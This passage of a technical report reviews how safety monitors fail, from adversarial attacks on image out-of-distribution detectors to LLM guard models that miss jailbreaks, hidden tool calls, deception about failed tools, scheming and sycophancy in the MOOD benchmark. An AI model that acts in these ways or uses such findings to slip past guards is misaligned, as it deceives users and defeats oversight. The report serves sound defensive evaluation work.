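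Detection may still be possible. People easily recognize slightly altered photographs, so robust classifiers can presumably exist, and by the converse result, so can robust detectors. Withstanding alterations twice as large is also useful if it is acceptable for the system to reject the images in between.

The theorem covers only alterations of limited size, measured by a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality (the distance between two images is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third). It doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign, because researchers usually measure a sticker by the area it covers, and that measure violates the inequality. The theorem also assumes that the original image belongs to a known class, so it doesn't apply when an attacker alters an image of an unknown object to resemble a known class.

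### Recent tests with fixed attacks

Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 detectors against fixed attacks and judged them all inadequate. The next table gives the AUROC of four common scores for separating attacked ImageNet images from ordinary ones with a ResNet-50. PGD, like BIM, repeats small steps. Both PGD and FGSM could change each colour value by up to 4/255.

| Score | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
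| Maximum softmax probability | 4.1% | 70.5% | 60.8% |
| Energy | 0.1% | 74.4% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.7% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.95% | 52.9% | 49.2% |

Almost every PGD image appeared more in-distribution than the ordinary images on the softmax and energy scores, although the attack had not targeted the monitor. PGD probably pushed the classifier so far towards the wrong class that its confidence was higher than on real photographs.

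These figures also limit recall. If the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary images, every attacked image the monitor catches must rank above at least 95% of the ordinary ones, so recall can't exceed the AUROC divided by 0.95. Under PGD, that limit is 4.3% for softmax and 0.13% for energy.

Mahalanobis distance showed the opposite pattern. A similar calculation shows that it caught at least 99% of the PGD images at the same threshold. But it missed at least 44% of the FGSM images, although FGSM is the simpler attack and had the same limit on perturbation size.

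Tramèr's check alone would have cast doubt on the PGD result. The ResNet-50 misclassified about 24% of ordinary images, and subtracting another 5% for false alarms and 1% for missed attacks leaves an implied accuracy of at least 70% at size 2/255. The best ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's audit reached 55% accuracy at half that size.

Lorenz and colleagues recommend that every new OOD detector be tested at least against strong fixed attacks on a shared dataset. They don't regard defence against attackers who adapt as the ultimate goal of OOD detection. That is reasonable for a detector meant to catch fog or unknown animals, but not for one that has to stop attackers.

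*TriScore* tested 16 detectors on four ImageNet networks with ten fixed attacks. Its own detector combines energy with the smallest feature change that would alter the prediction and with how much the class probabilities change when the image is mirrored or cropped. The table gives the share of ordinary images that a monitor had to reject to catch 95% of the others, averaged over the four networks. Rejecting images at random would give 95%.

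| Score | Unaltered images of new classes | Attacked images of known classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum softmax probability | 58% | 87% |
| Energy | 63% | 90% |
| ViM | 46% | 89% |
| TriScore | 54% | 81% |

Of the detectors compared, ViM did best on new classes but lost most of its advantage under attack. TriScore had the highest average AUROC under attack on all four networks, but it would have to reject four in five ordinary images to catch 95% of the attacked ones. These figures measure OOD recall, because the test counts every attacked image as one to reject, even if the classifier still labels it correctly. *TriScore* also reports that its detector is not robust against an attacker who knows how it works.

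### Recent tests with attacks on the monitor's score

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tested two kinds of attack on the monitor's score. The first altered images of new classes to look familiar, and every such image that passes the monitor is an undetected error. The second altered ordinary images to look unfamiliar. This causes no undetected errors, but an attacker could use it to put the system out of service.

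On CIFAR-10, one unprotected score based on the spread of the softmax probabilities had an AUROC of 56.9% when an attacker could alter images from new classes by up to 2/255. The AUROC fell to 24.1% at 4/255 and to 3.5% at 8/255. At 8/255, a monitor that accepted 95% of ordinary images could have caught at most 3.7% of the altered ones.

The proposed defence, ROSS, adds random noise to 25 copies of each image and takes the median of their scores. It then raises the result if the median already looks familiar and the 25 scores agree closely. The idea is that noise changes the scores of unfamiliar images more. The amount of noise makes a large difference to the AUROC:

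| Noise | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Light (0.025) | 91.2% | 77.7% | 55.7% | 18.9% |
| Default (0.1) | 84.7% | 78.8% | 71.6% | 54.3% |
| Heavy (0.25) | 58.8% | 57.7% | 57.2% | 50.5% |

Compared with light noise, the default setting scores 6 points lower on unaltered images and 35 points higher against the largest alterations, though its 54.3% there is still close to guessing. With heavy noise, the monitor performs poorly even without an attack. On CIFAR-100, the best version of ROSS reached only 44.7% at 8/255.

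These attacks targeted the underlying score rather than ROSS as a whole. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS itself and found that attack weaker. This is somewhat reassuring, but a stronger attack may exist, so the figures for ROSS are again upper limits.

Another approach is to train the network on attacked images from the start. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) did this for CIFAR-10 and tested the detector with increasingly strong PGD attacks. The strongest attack lowered the AUROC by only 6.72% but doubled the FPR95. The detector therefore either accepted twice as many OOD images or rejected twice as many ordinary images, depending on which images count as positive.

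## Safety classifiers for language models on unfamiliar conversations

Language models, the systems that write a chatbot's replies, also face attackers and unusual inputs. Many operators protect them with a guard model, a classifier that reads a conversation and labels it safe or unsafe. If the label is "unsafe", the operator can block the reply or send the conversation to a human reviewer. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are widely used guard models.

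In this report, the guard model is the classifier, and the monitor is whatever checks the guard's labels. Guard models are often called monitors elsewhere because they watch a language model. An undetected error occurs when the guard labels an unsafe conversation safe and the monitor accepts that label.

Safety classifiers, also called guards, make more errors on inputs unlike their training data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested the guard Qwen3Guard-8B on 1,300 prompts from public test sets and 145 newly written ones. Its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. The guard may have seen some of the public prompts in training, which would explain part of the gap.

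### Seven kinds of failure left out of training

Companies train safety classifiers on huge collections of unsafe conversations, so outsiders testing an existing classifier can't tell which failures are new to it. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own classifiers on a deliberately narrow dataset. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

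The training set has 85,164 conversations. The researchers took users' prompts from a public collection and had a language model write replies with a set degree of harmful intent. A second model then scored how harmful each reply actually was, and this score decided the label. The guards started from general-purpose language models, which had probably read about many kinds of harm, but the guards' own training left out seven kinds of failure:

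| Failure | Example | Test conversations |
|---|---|---:|
| Jailbreaks | A user asks about sabotaging an airliner in a simple letter code, and the assistant answers. | 583 |
| Deception about missing tools | The software for creating a playlist returns an error, but the assistant says the playlist is ready. | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | Asked whether 17 is prime, the assistant also emails the user's stored data without mentioning it. | 1,488 |
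| Insecure code | The assistant writes a web app that lets an intruder tamper with its database. | 1,998 |
| Scheming | The assistant's private notes plan to steer an angry driver into danger. | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | A user claims to have murdered 13 people, and the assistant gushes with praise. | 2,203 |
| Controlling | Asked about returning an item without a receipt, the assistant encourages the user to lie and make a scene. | 1,499 |

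The first four kinds have unusual prompts. The last three have ordinary prompts but unusual replies.

Feng and colleagues checked whether these failures were absent from training by having another language model search samples of the training data for them. It found matches in less than 3% of the guard's training sample for six of the seven kinds, but in 7.8% for controlling replies. They attribute most matches to mistakes by the searching model. But the guard also caught controlling replies more often than any other kind, so they may have been more familiar to it than the rest.

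### Two measures of unfamiliarity

Feng and colleagues then added OOD detectors to the guard. One uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually follow have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the usual formula is:

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n )

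A text has a perplexity of 2 if a language model gives every token a probability of 1/2. The researchers trained a language model to predict safe conversations, so a conversation unlike those should have a higher perplexity.

Because perplexity averages over all tokens, a few very surprising ones have little effect. Suppose ordinary tokens have probability 0.5. A 100-token conversation with five tokens at 0.001 has a perplexity of 2.7, while one with 40 tokens at 0.1 has a perplexity of 3.8. The second conversation scores as more unusual, although none of its tokens is nearly as surprising as the five in the first.

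The other detector uses Mahalanobis distance, this time from a single cloud of safe conversations. It computes the distance from the guard's internal values at the last token of the conversation, where the guard makes its decision.

To combine a detector with the guard, the researchers added the two scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

A high S_guard means the conversation looks unsafe, and a high S_OOD means it looks unfamiliar. The weight λ is the largest value that does not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations. When the researchers used both OOD detectors, they put the two scores on a common scale and averaged them. The monitor flags a conversation if S(x) exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, or about 22. They used no unfamiliar conversations to set λ or the threshold.

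An invented example, with λ = 0.1 and a threshold of 7, shows how the sum works:

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined score | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Familiar and safe | −2 | 60 | 4 | Accept |
| Familiar and unsafe | 3 | 60 | 9 | Flag |
| Unfamiliar, and the guard leans towards "safe" | −2 | 100 | 8 | Flag |
| Unfamiliar, and the guard is very sure of "safe" | −6 | 100 | 4 | Accept |

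The distance corrects the guard's label in the third row but not in the fourth, where the guard's confidence is too high. Setting a separate threshold for each score, as Li and colleagues did for images, would flag both rows.

### What the detectors caught

The main results are for guards built on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model with 9 billion parameters. The table gives recall on unsafe conversations at the 1% false alarm rate.

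| Unsafe conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
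| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| **Average of all eight rows** | **38.8%** | **43.1%** | **44.8%** | **45.7%** |
| **Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds** | **31.3%** | **36.3%** | **38.1%** | **39.2%** |

Feng and colleagues report that adding the detectors raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%, but those averages include the familiar conversations. On the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, recall rose by about eight points, from 31.3% to 39.2%. On average across those seven kinds, the combined system still missed about three in five unsafe conversations.

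The best result any method achieved on the two tool-use sets and insecure code was 14.7%, on hidden tool calls. It came from a language model asked to rate each conversation against written rules. With both detectors, the guard caught only about 55 of the 4,944 conversations in these three sets.

Flagging conversations at random would have caught 1% of the missing-tool deceptions and 1% of the insecure code. The guard alone caught 0.6% of the deceptions and none of the insecure code, so it was less likely to flag these conversations than ordinary safe ones. It probably missed them because they look harmless. A false claim that a playlist exists contains no threatening words, and recognizing the lie requires comparing the reply with the error message.

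The size of the Mahalanobis gain depends on where the detector takes its values. Feng and colleagues tried six versions, using either the guard or the original language model and either the last token or a summary of all tokens. The best version had an average recall of 38.1% on the unfamiliar kinds, while the other five had 32% to 33%, barely above the guard alone. If the researchers picked the best version after seeing these results, 38.1% is a somewhat optimistic estimate. But the same version also improved average recall on all five of the other models they tested, so the gain is unlikely to be due to selection alone.

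Lowering the guard's threshold is a simpler way to catch more unsafe conversations. At a false alarm rate of 2% instead of 1%, the guard alone reached 44.1% on the eight-row average, close to the 45.7% it reached with both detectors at 1%. An operator who can review twice as many familiar conversations could get most of the benefit without any detector. The detectors still help at 2%, where adding Mahalanobis distance raised the average to 56.3%.

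Feng and colleagues also conclude that adding OOD detection helps more than using a guard 20 times larger. Their results support this for the Qwen2.5 models but not for the Gemma models. The smallest Qwen2.5 guard, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 36.7% with both detectors, while the largest, with 32 billion, averaged 36.0% without them. The smallest Gemma guard reached 34.8% with both detectors, while the largest reached 40.4% without them.

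### When each detector helps

Perplexity works best when the whole reply is unusual. A sycophantic reply has many surprising tokens because it is full of flattering words that rarely appear in the safe training conversations, but a deceptive tool call has only a few in a long exchange. Using perplexity lowered recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%, perhaps because the rest of such a conversation is rigidly formatted, computer-readable text, which is easy to predict.

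Feng and colleagues plotted the internal values of their largest Qwen guard in two dimensions. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay along the same line, so Mahalanobis distance added little to the information the guard already had. Tool-use and insecure-code conversations lay far from the line, and the distance gave its largest proportional improvements in recall on them.

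However, those proportions are relative to very low starting values. On this guard, recall on insecure code rose from 0.0% to 3.2%, which is an infinite relative improvement but still left 97% undetected. In percentage points, the largest gains were on jailbreaks (32.0% to 54.2%) and scheming (24.8% to 43.4%). Distance from the line therefore doesn't predict how many additional errors the detector will catch.

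### Harmless conversations in Swahili

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector also flags harmless conversations if they are unusual enough. To measure this, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, which the guard's training data did not include. They kept the thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor | Recall on the seven unfamiliar kinds | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
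|---|---:|---:|
| Guard alone | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Guard and a language model's stated uncertainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |
| Guard and perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both detectors | 39.2% | 97.8% |

With both detectors, a Swahili speaker could hardly use the service. Using perplexity alone seems better, since it provides about five of the eight points of extra recall and flags one-ninth as many Swahili conversations.

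The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data for the Mahalanobis distance. The share of conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8% by their eight-row measure.

A simplified calculation shows how 20 examples among tens of thousands could do this. Suppose that Swahili differs from the familiar conversations by d units in one direction, and that familiar conversations have a variance of v in that direction. The squared distance is d²/v. If 20 of the n training conversations are now in Swahili, they add about 20d²/n to the variance, and the squared distance becomes:

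d² / (v + 20d²/n)

The squared distance never exceeds n/20, however large d is. With n = 40,000, v = 1 and d = 200, the distance falls from 200 to about 44. Twenty examples have such a large effect because the familiar conversations barely varied in that direction.

The same change also makes unsafe Swahili conversations look more familiar to the monitor, so detecting them depends more on the guard. MOOD has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so it doesn't measure how many errors the remedy lets through. The guard's 0.0% false alarm rate on Swahili doesn't show that it can detect unsafe conversations, because a guard that couldn't process Swahili and labeled everything safe would have the same rate.

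*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested existing safety classifiers on prompts in ten African languages, including Swahili. Nearly half of the classifiers had an F1 of 53.1% or lower, while random labels would score about 50% because about half the prompts were unsafe. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, and the others tended to flag harmless ones. A general language model adapted to African languages reached 90.6%, so the task is feasible, but an operator would need a safety classifier that works in the language as well as a detector that treats the language as in-distribution.

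Someone also has to confirm that the 20 examples are harmless, and operators would probably need reviewers who speak Swahili for this, rather than another language model. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports that Swahili was one of three languages in which models' safety judgments differed most from people's in a joint exercise by national AI safety institutes.

### Shifts that nobody foresaw

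The remedy doesn't require anyone to predict a shift. When a new kind of harmless conversation arrives, the detector flags it, reviewers check some examples, and engineers add those to the training data. This should work well for a new language or a popular new use of the product, because either quickly produces 20 examples. Until then, the operator has to accept that the detector will flag almost all of these conversations.

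Adding reviewed conversations works less well for harmless oddities that are each different, because reviewing one reveals little about the next. The Swahili test was also an easy case, since the 20 added conversations were of the same kind as the test conversations. Dang and colleagues found that, for thresholds on images, examples of the exact shift help much more than examples of other shifts, and nobody has shown that 20 Swahili examples would reduce false alarms in Yoruba.

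Unsafe conversations are harder to handle. If a new failure gets past both the guard and the detectors, as nearly all the insecure code did, no reviewer sees it and nobody adds it to the training data.

Broader training might help with failures that nobody anticipated. To check this, Feng and colleagues trained a guard on six of the seven unusual kinds and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each kind. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, average recall on the kind left out was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% from adding both detectors to the original guard. Recall reached 81.6% on scheming but was still only 1.9% on insecure code.

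The researchers warn against relying on varied training, because much of this gain may come from similarities between the test sets, such as the two involving tools. To separate the effects of variety and similarity, they also trained guards on one additional kind of conversation each and counted a conversation as caught if any of those guards flagged it. On most kinds, these guards together caught about as many conversations as the single guard trained on all six.

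That comparison favors the union because each of its guards could flag 1% of safe conversations, for a total of up to 6%, while the single guard could flag only 1%. The single guard matched the union with fewer false alarms, which suggests that varied training helps more than Feng and colleagues conclude. Operators could also add OOD detectors to a guard with varied training, but the experiment did not include this combination.

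Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, go further and do without a guard model. Their detector learns only from safe English text and flags anything that differs from it. They report an AUROC of about 98% for toxic text in each of 14 languages, and conclude that harmful content has the same recognizable pattern in all of them.

Their tests don't establish this, because the safe texts came from the detector's own safe collection while the harmful ones came from other datasets. A detector that only detected Japanese would separate harmful Japanese text from harmless English text very well. Feng and colleagues' Swahili test checks for this problem, and a similar test with harmless text in each language would show whether the 98% comes from detecting harm or only from detecting language.

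Even in English, the detector's results varied greatly between datasets. When set to catch 95% of the offensive social-media posts in one dataset, it also flagged 2% of safe prompts. Catching 95% of the harmful material in BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers, meant flagging at least 78% of safe prompts. The social-media posts are probably easier to detect because they differ from the safe prompts in style as well as harmfulness.

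### Alarms for a stream of conversations

A safety classifier that starts to fail on a new kind of conversation will probably fail on many conversations of that kind. An operator could therefore monitor the whole stream of inputs for a change, even if no single input looks suspicious. True labels usually arrive days or weeks later, if at all, so an alarm for such a change has to work without them. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested such alarms on the scores that safety classifiers give to incoming prompts.

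The method uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the difference between two sets of numbers. The monitor stores a fixed set of reference scores from normal operation and keeps a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores. For every possible score x, it compares the share of recent scores at or below x with the share of reference scores at or below x. The test statistic is the largest gap:

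D = maxₓ | F_recent(x) − F_reference(x) |

If 90% of the reference scores but only 55% of the recent ones are below 0.5, D is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold. Leong set this threshold by running 50 streams without any shift, recording the largest D in each, and taking the 97th percentile of these values.

The main experiment used four safety classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two much smaller models. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted sets: reworded harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (a form of English spoken in Singapore), long texts with harmful passages, known jailbreaks, and prompts with machine-generated endings. Two window sizes and 20 random repetitions of each combination brought the total to 800 runs.

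A run counted as a detection if the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). It never missed a shift completely. In the other 106 runs, it raised an alarm too early, on the matching stream, or both. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

The delay averaged 24 to 37 prompts on every shift for the smaller models, but for Llama Guard it ranged from 28 prompts with machine-generated endings to 94 with Singlish.

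These figures measure how quickly the scores changed, not how quickly the classifier began to fail. The streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm by giving the new prompts high scores. But if a classifier gives unsafe conversations the same scores as ordinary safe ones, D does not change and the errors continue without an alarm.

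Leong also tested a monitor that compares the classifier's internal features instead of its scores. In principle, it can detect a shift that leaves the scores unchanged. It detected all 120 shifted streams in a smaller test, but each window contained only shifted prompts, which made the task easier.

### How many errors pass before the alarm

The number of errors before an alarm is roughly the number of shifted inputs that arrive before it, multiplied by the classifier's error rate on those inputs. Leong did not measure these error rates, so the table uses assumed rates of 20% and 60%. The first row uses the average delay in the main experiment. The other rows use delays from simulations in which only part of the traffic shifted. The last row is for CUSUM, a test that adds up small deviations over time.

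| Share of traffic that shifts | Test | Inputs before alarm | Shifted inputs before alarm | Errors at 20% | Errors at 60% |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | KS | 40 | 40 | 8 | 24 |
| 20% | KS | 365 | 73 | 15 | 44 |
| 12% | KS | 1,421 | 171 | 34 | 102 |
| 4% | CUSUM | 931 | 37 | 7 | 22 |

A partial shift takes much longer to detect because most scores in the window are still ordinary. In the third row, the KS test raised an alarm in only 55% of streams, so in the other 45% errors would continue beyond the 1,421 inputs shown.

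In a busy service, the response to an alarm may matter more than the delay before it. At ten inputs a second, 40 inputs arrive in four seconds. If all the traffic has shifted, the error rate is 20%, and engineers take an hour to respond, the classifier makes another 7,200 errors. An automatic response, such as sending every conversation to a slower and more careful guard, would prevent many of these errors, but every false alarm would also trigger it.

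False alarms could be frequent. In the main experiment, 5.6% of the 500-prompt streams without a shift set off an alarm. At the same rate, a service that receives a million prompts a day, or 2,000 streams of that length, would have about 110 false alarms daily.

Ordinary variety in the traffic makes this worse. Leong mixed harmless prompts from sources including general chat, computer code and creative writing, and the false alarm rate for one of the small classifiers rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. Operators should therefore calibrate the alarm on their own traffic, and probably recalibrate it whenever that traffic changes for harmless reasons. CUSUM may be less reliable on mixed traffic, where its false alarm rate was about 7% in one run and 100% in another.

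### Recalibrating after an alarm

After an alarm, an operator could also try to adjust the classifier to the new inputs without waiting for labels. Leong tested this using conformal prediction, giving each input a set of labels meant to include the true one 90% of the time. If the set contains both "safe" and "unsafe", or neither, the system abstains. When inputs shift, the method gives more weight to the old labelled examples that most resemble the new inputs.

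To find old examples that resemble the new inputs, the adjustment trains a simple model to tell old inputs from new ones using the classifier's internal features. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated them perfectly. No old example resembled the new inputs, so every one received the same minimum weight and the adjustment had almost no effect.

Reducing the features to 32 dimensions made the separation imperfect and the weights useful again. On known jailbreaks, the share of label sets that included the true label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But a set with both labels always includes the true one, and Leong did not measure how often the system gave two-label sets. Some of the improvement may therefore come from abstaining on many more prompts, which people or another system would have to check.

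## From undetected errors to accidents

Error recall counts every wrong prediction equally, but the harm depends on what the system does next. Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, point out that reading a "30" sign as "20" is less serious than reading a stop sign as "30". Rejecting a prediction doesn't always remove the danger, because the car or aircraft still has to do something and the fallback may carry its own risks. These systems also make many predictions a second, so an error can recur for as long as the scene stays the same.

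### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guérin and colleagues score the consequences of a prediction in two ways. The safety return adds up how safe the system is at each moment from the prediction until the end of the episode. The mission return adds up its progress with its task in the same way. They then compare the classifier alone, the classifier with its monitor, and an ideal classifier that is always right. Three averages follow:

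- Safety gain is the safety return with the monitor minus the safety return without it.
- Residual hazard is the ideal classifier's safety return minus the safety return with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the mission return without the monitor minus the mission return with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the classifier alone.

For plain classification, the safety return is 0 if the monitor accepts a wrong prediction and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the monitor rejects a right prediction and 1 otherwise. If the classifier's error rate is e, the three measures become familiar ones multiplied by a constant:

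safety gain = e × error recall

residual hazard = e × (1 − error recall)

availability cost = (1 − e) × false alarm rate

In the invented example of 1,000 road signs, the monitor rejected 48 errors, accepted 72 errors and rejected 87 correct readings. Dividing these counts by 1,000 gives a safety gain of 0.048, a residual hazard of 0.072 and an availability cost of 0.087.

Anyone who judges a monitor by error recall therefore assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that every rejection is safe. Engineers can use the returns to replace those assumptions. Suppose only 10 of the 72 undetected errors are as bad as a missed stop sign, and the other 62 each do a tenth as much harm. The residual hazard then falls from 0.072 to about 0.016, even though the monitor has made the same decisions.

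### Stopping for a pedestrian

Guérin and colleagues applied the measures to a simulated car on a city street. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. An emergency system stops the car if an object detector, a network that locates and labels objects in an image, finds a pedestrian in the danger zone ahead. The monitor raises an alarm, which also stops the car, if the image has too little contrast or if objects appear or jump implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times, using 12 kinds of image fault such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

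| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of the detection errors (0.187 of a total 0.247, first row) but prevented only half of the accidents (second row). Without it, about 15% of the 53 runs, or roughly 8, would have ended in an accident, so it prevented about 4.

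The loss of availability rises so sharply because an alarm ends the run. The first row implies a false alarm rate of about 9% per frame, and each run lasted 220 frames. If false alarms occurred at random, the car would drive for about 12 frames before the first one. The actual false alarms probably cluster in the runs with the worst images, which would explain why the loss was 80% and not higher.

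The monitor also compares badly with a much simpler policy. Cancelling a random 80% of trips would lose no more driving time than using the monitor did, and would avoid about 80% of the accidents. Eight accidents are too few for a precise comparison, but there is no evidence in them that the monitor stopped the car at the right moments. The simulated car also stops instantly, from one frame to the next. A real car needs distance to brake, so a late alarm would help it less.

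### Choosing where to land a drone

In the second case, a drone that has lost track of its position must land in a city. A network labels each pixel of a low-resolution photograph as road, building, tree and so on, and proposes circular landing zones that appear to contain no roads or buildings. The monitor checks each proposed zone at full resolution and rejects any in which it finds a road or building pixel. The drone chooses the best remaining zone. If none remains, it stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

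Guérin and colleagues tested this on 420 images, 70 originals and five altered copies of each:

| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each proposed zone | 0.805 | 0.195 |
| The zone where the drone lands | 0.108 | 0.212 |

The figures in the first row add up to 1, so they appear to be shares of the unsafe zones. That would make 0.805 a recall, meaning the monitor rejected about four in five unsafe zones. The second row uses a safety score for the final landing place, so its 0.108 is not on the same scale as 0.805. A fairer comparison is the share of the hazard that the monitor removed, which is 0.108 out of 0.320, or 34%.

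Guérin and colleagues attribute the difference to good zones that the monitor rejected. Suppose the only safe zone is a meadow with a score of 0.9, and the monitor labels a shadow on it as road. The drone opens its parachute at once, perhaps above a busy street, where the score is 0, so the safety gain for that image is −0.9. If the gain were measured zone by zone, this false alarm would not lower it.

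### A safety case in which rejection means not braking

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their system, SMIRK, brakes for pedestrians in a simulator, on rural roads in clear daylight with no other traffic. It works in four steps:

1. A radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds.
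2. An object detector looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder compresses that part of the image and tries to reconstruct it. The monitor rejects the detection if the reconstruction is poor, which suggests that the object is unlike the training data.
4. If the detection also passes some simple checks, such as that pedestrians do not fly, the car brakes.

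An alarm from the monitor stops the car in Guérin and colleagues' simulation, but in SMIRK it prevents the car from braking. SMIRK's monitor is meant to prevent "ghost braking", such as braking for a traffic cone, which can be fatal and leaves the driver no chance to react. It does not protect against missed pedestrians, because it runs only after the object detector reports a pedestrian.

| Measure, on separate verification images | Object detector alone | With the monitor | Limit applied |
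|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | 7% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% | 3% |

The safety case depends on the monitor because the object detector alone fails the first requirement. But the monitor removed 307 false detections within 80 m and caused 2,762 additional missed pedestrians, about nine for every false detection it removed. Roughly half of the false detections involved real children whose outlines the object detector had drawn badly, so braking for them would have been right.

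The verification images contained a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker, and 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were of the road worker. The training images showed only a businessman and two people in more casual clothes, so the monitor probably rejected the road worker because he looked unfamiliar. This is the same kind of mistake as rejecting a correctly read stop sign in snow, but here the car fails to brake for a man in the road. Once SMIRK's monitor has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it in every later image.

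Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but it is doubtful that it meets the third one in the table. As written, that requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but they use a limit of 3% in their results. The object detector alone meets both limits, while the full system meets only the 3% limit.

In 25 complete driving tests with pedestrians, SMIRK braked every time and avoided 23 collisions. It also ignored every non-pedestrian object, but these were plain spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how the autoencoder would handle the animals, signs and plastic bags found on real roads.

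### Dangerous errors per hour

A safety engineer usually wants to know how often a system will fail dangerously. A first estimate multiplies four numbers:

dangerous undetected errors per hour = N × e × (1 − R) × h

Here N is the number of predictions per hour, e is the classifier's error rate, R is the monitor's error recall, and h is the share of undetected errors that would cause harm.

SMIRK's camera takes 10 images a second, or 36,000 an hour. Suppose a system with that camera misclassifies 1% of images, and one undetected error in 1,000 would cause harm:

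| Error recall | Undetected errors per hour | Dangerous ones per hour | Average time between dangerous ones |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% (no monitor) | 360 | 0.36 | 3 hours |
| 40% | 216 | 0.22 | 5 hours |
| 75% | 90 | 0.09 | 11 hours |
| 90% | 36 | 0.036 | 28 hours |
| 99% | 3.6 | 0.0036 | 278 hours |

The monitor would need an error recall of 99.9997% to reduce dangerous errors to one in a million hours on its own. Real monitors are far below this, so most of the improvement has to come from the other factors. Designers can make the classifier more accurate, or reduce h by adding a second sensor or keeping a driver who can brake.

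At a false alarm rate of 5%, this system would also reject about 1,780 correct predictions an hour, or one every two seconds. A car could not stop each time, so a practical system would need a milder response or would have to wait for several alarms in a row, which would delay its reaction to real errors.

The formula also treats each image as a separate event, but Borg and colleagues' figures show that misses can cluster. SMIRK's object detector missed 0.14% of pedestrians within 80 m. If misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. The actual share was 0.13%, about 70 times as high. With the monitor, 2.0% of pedestrians went undetected, and sequences with two or more misses were about six times as common as they would be if misses were independent.

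An hour's 36 undetected errors could be 36 isolated images, each followed by a correctly classified one a tenth of a second later, or a single failure lasting 3.6 seconds, in which a car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h travels 70 metres. The single long failure is far more dangerous, so it is better to count continuous episodes of error and to estimate h separately for short and long ones.

### When the monitor and the classifier fail together

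R in the formula has to come from the classifier's actual errors, so it isn't enough to measure how often the monitor fails in some other test and multiply that rate by the classifier's error rate. This shortcut would give one undetected error in 10,000 predictions if the classifier is wrong 1% of the time and the monitor misses 1% of unfamiliar inputs.

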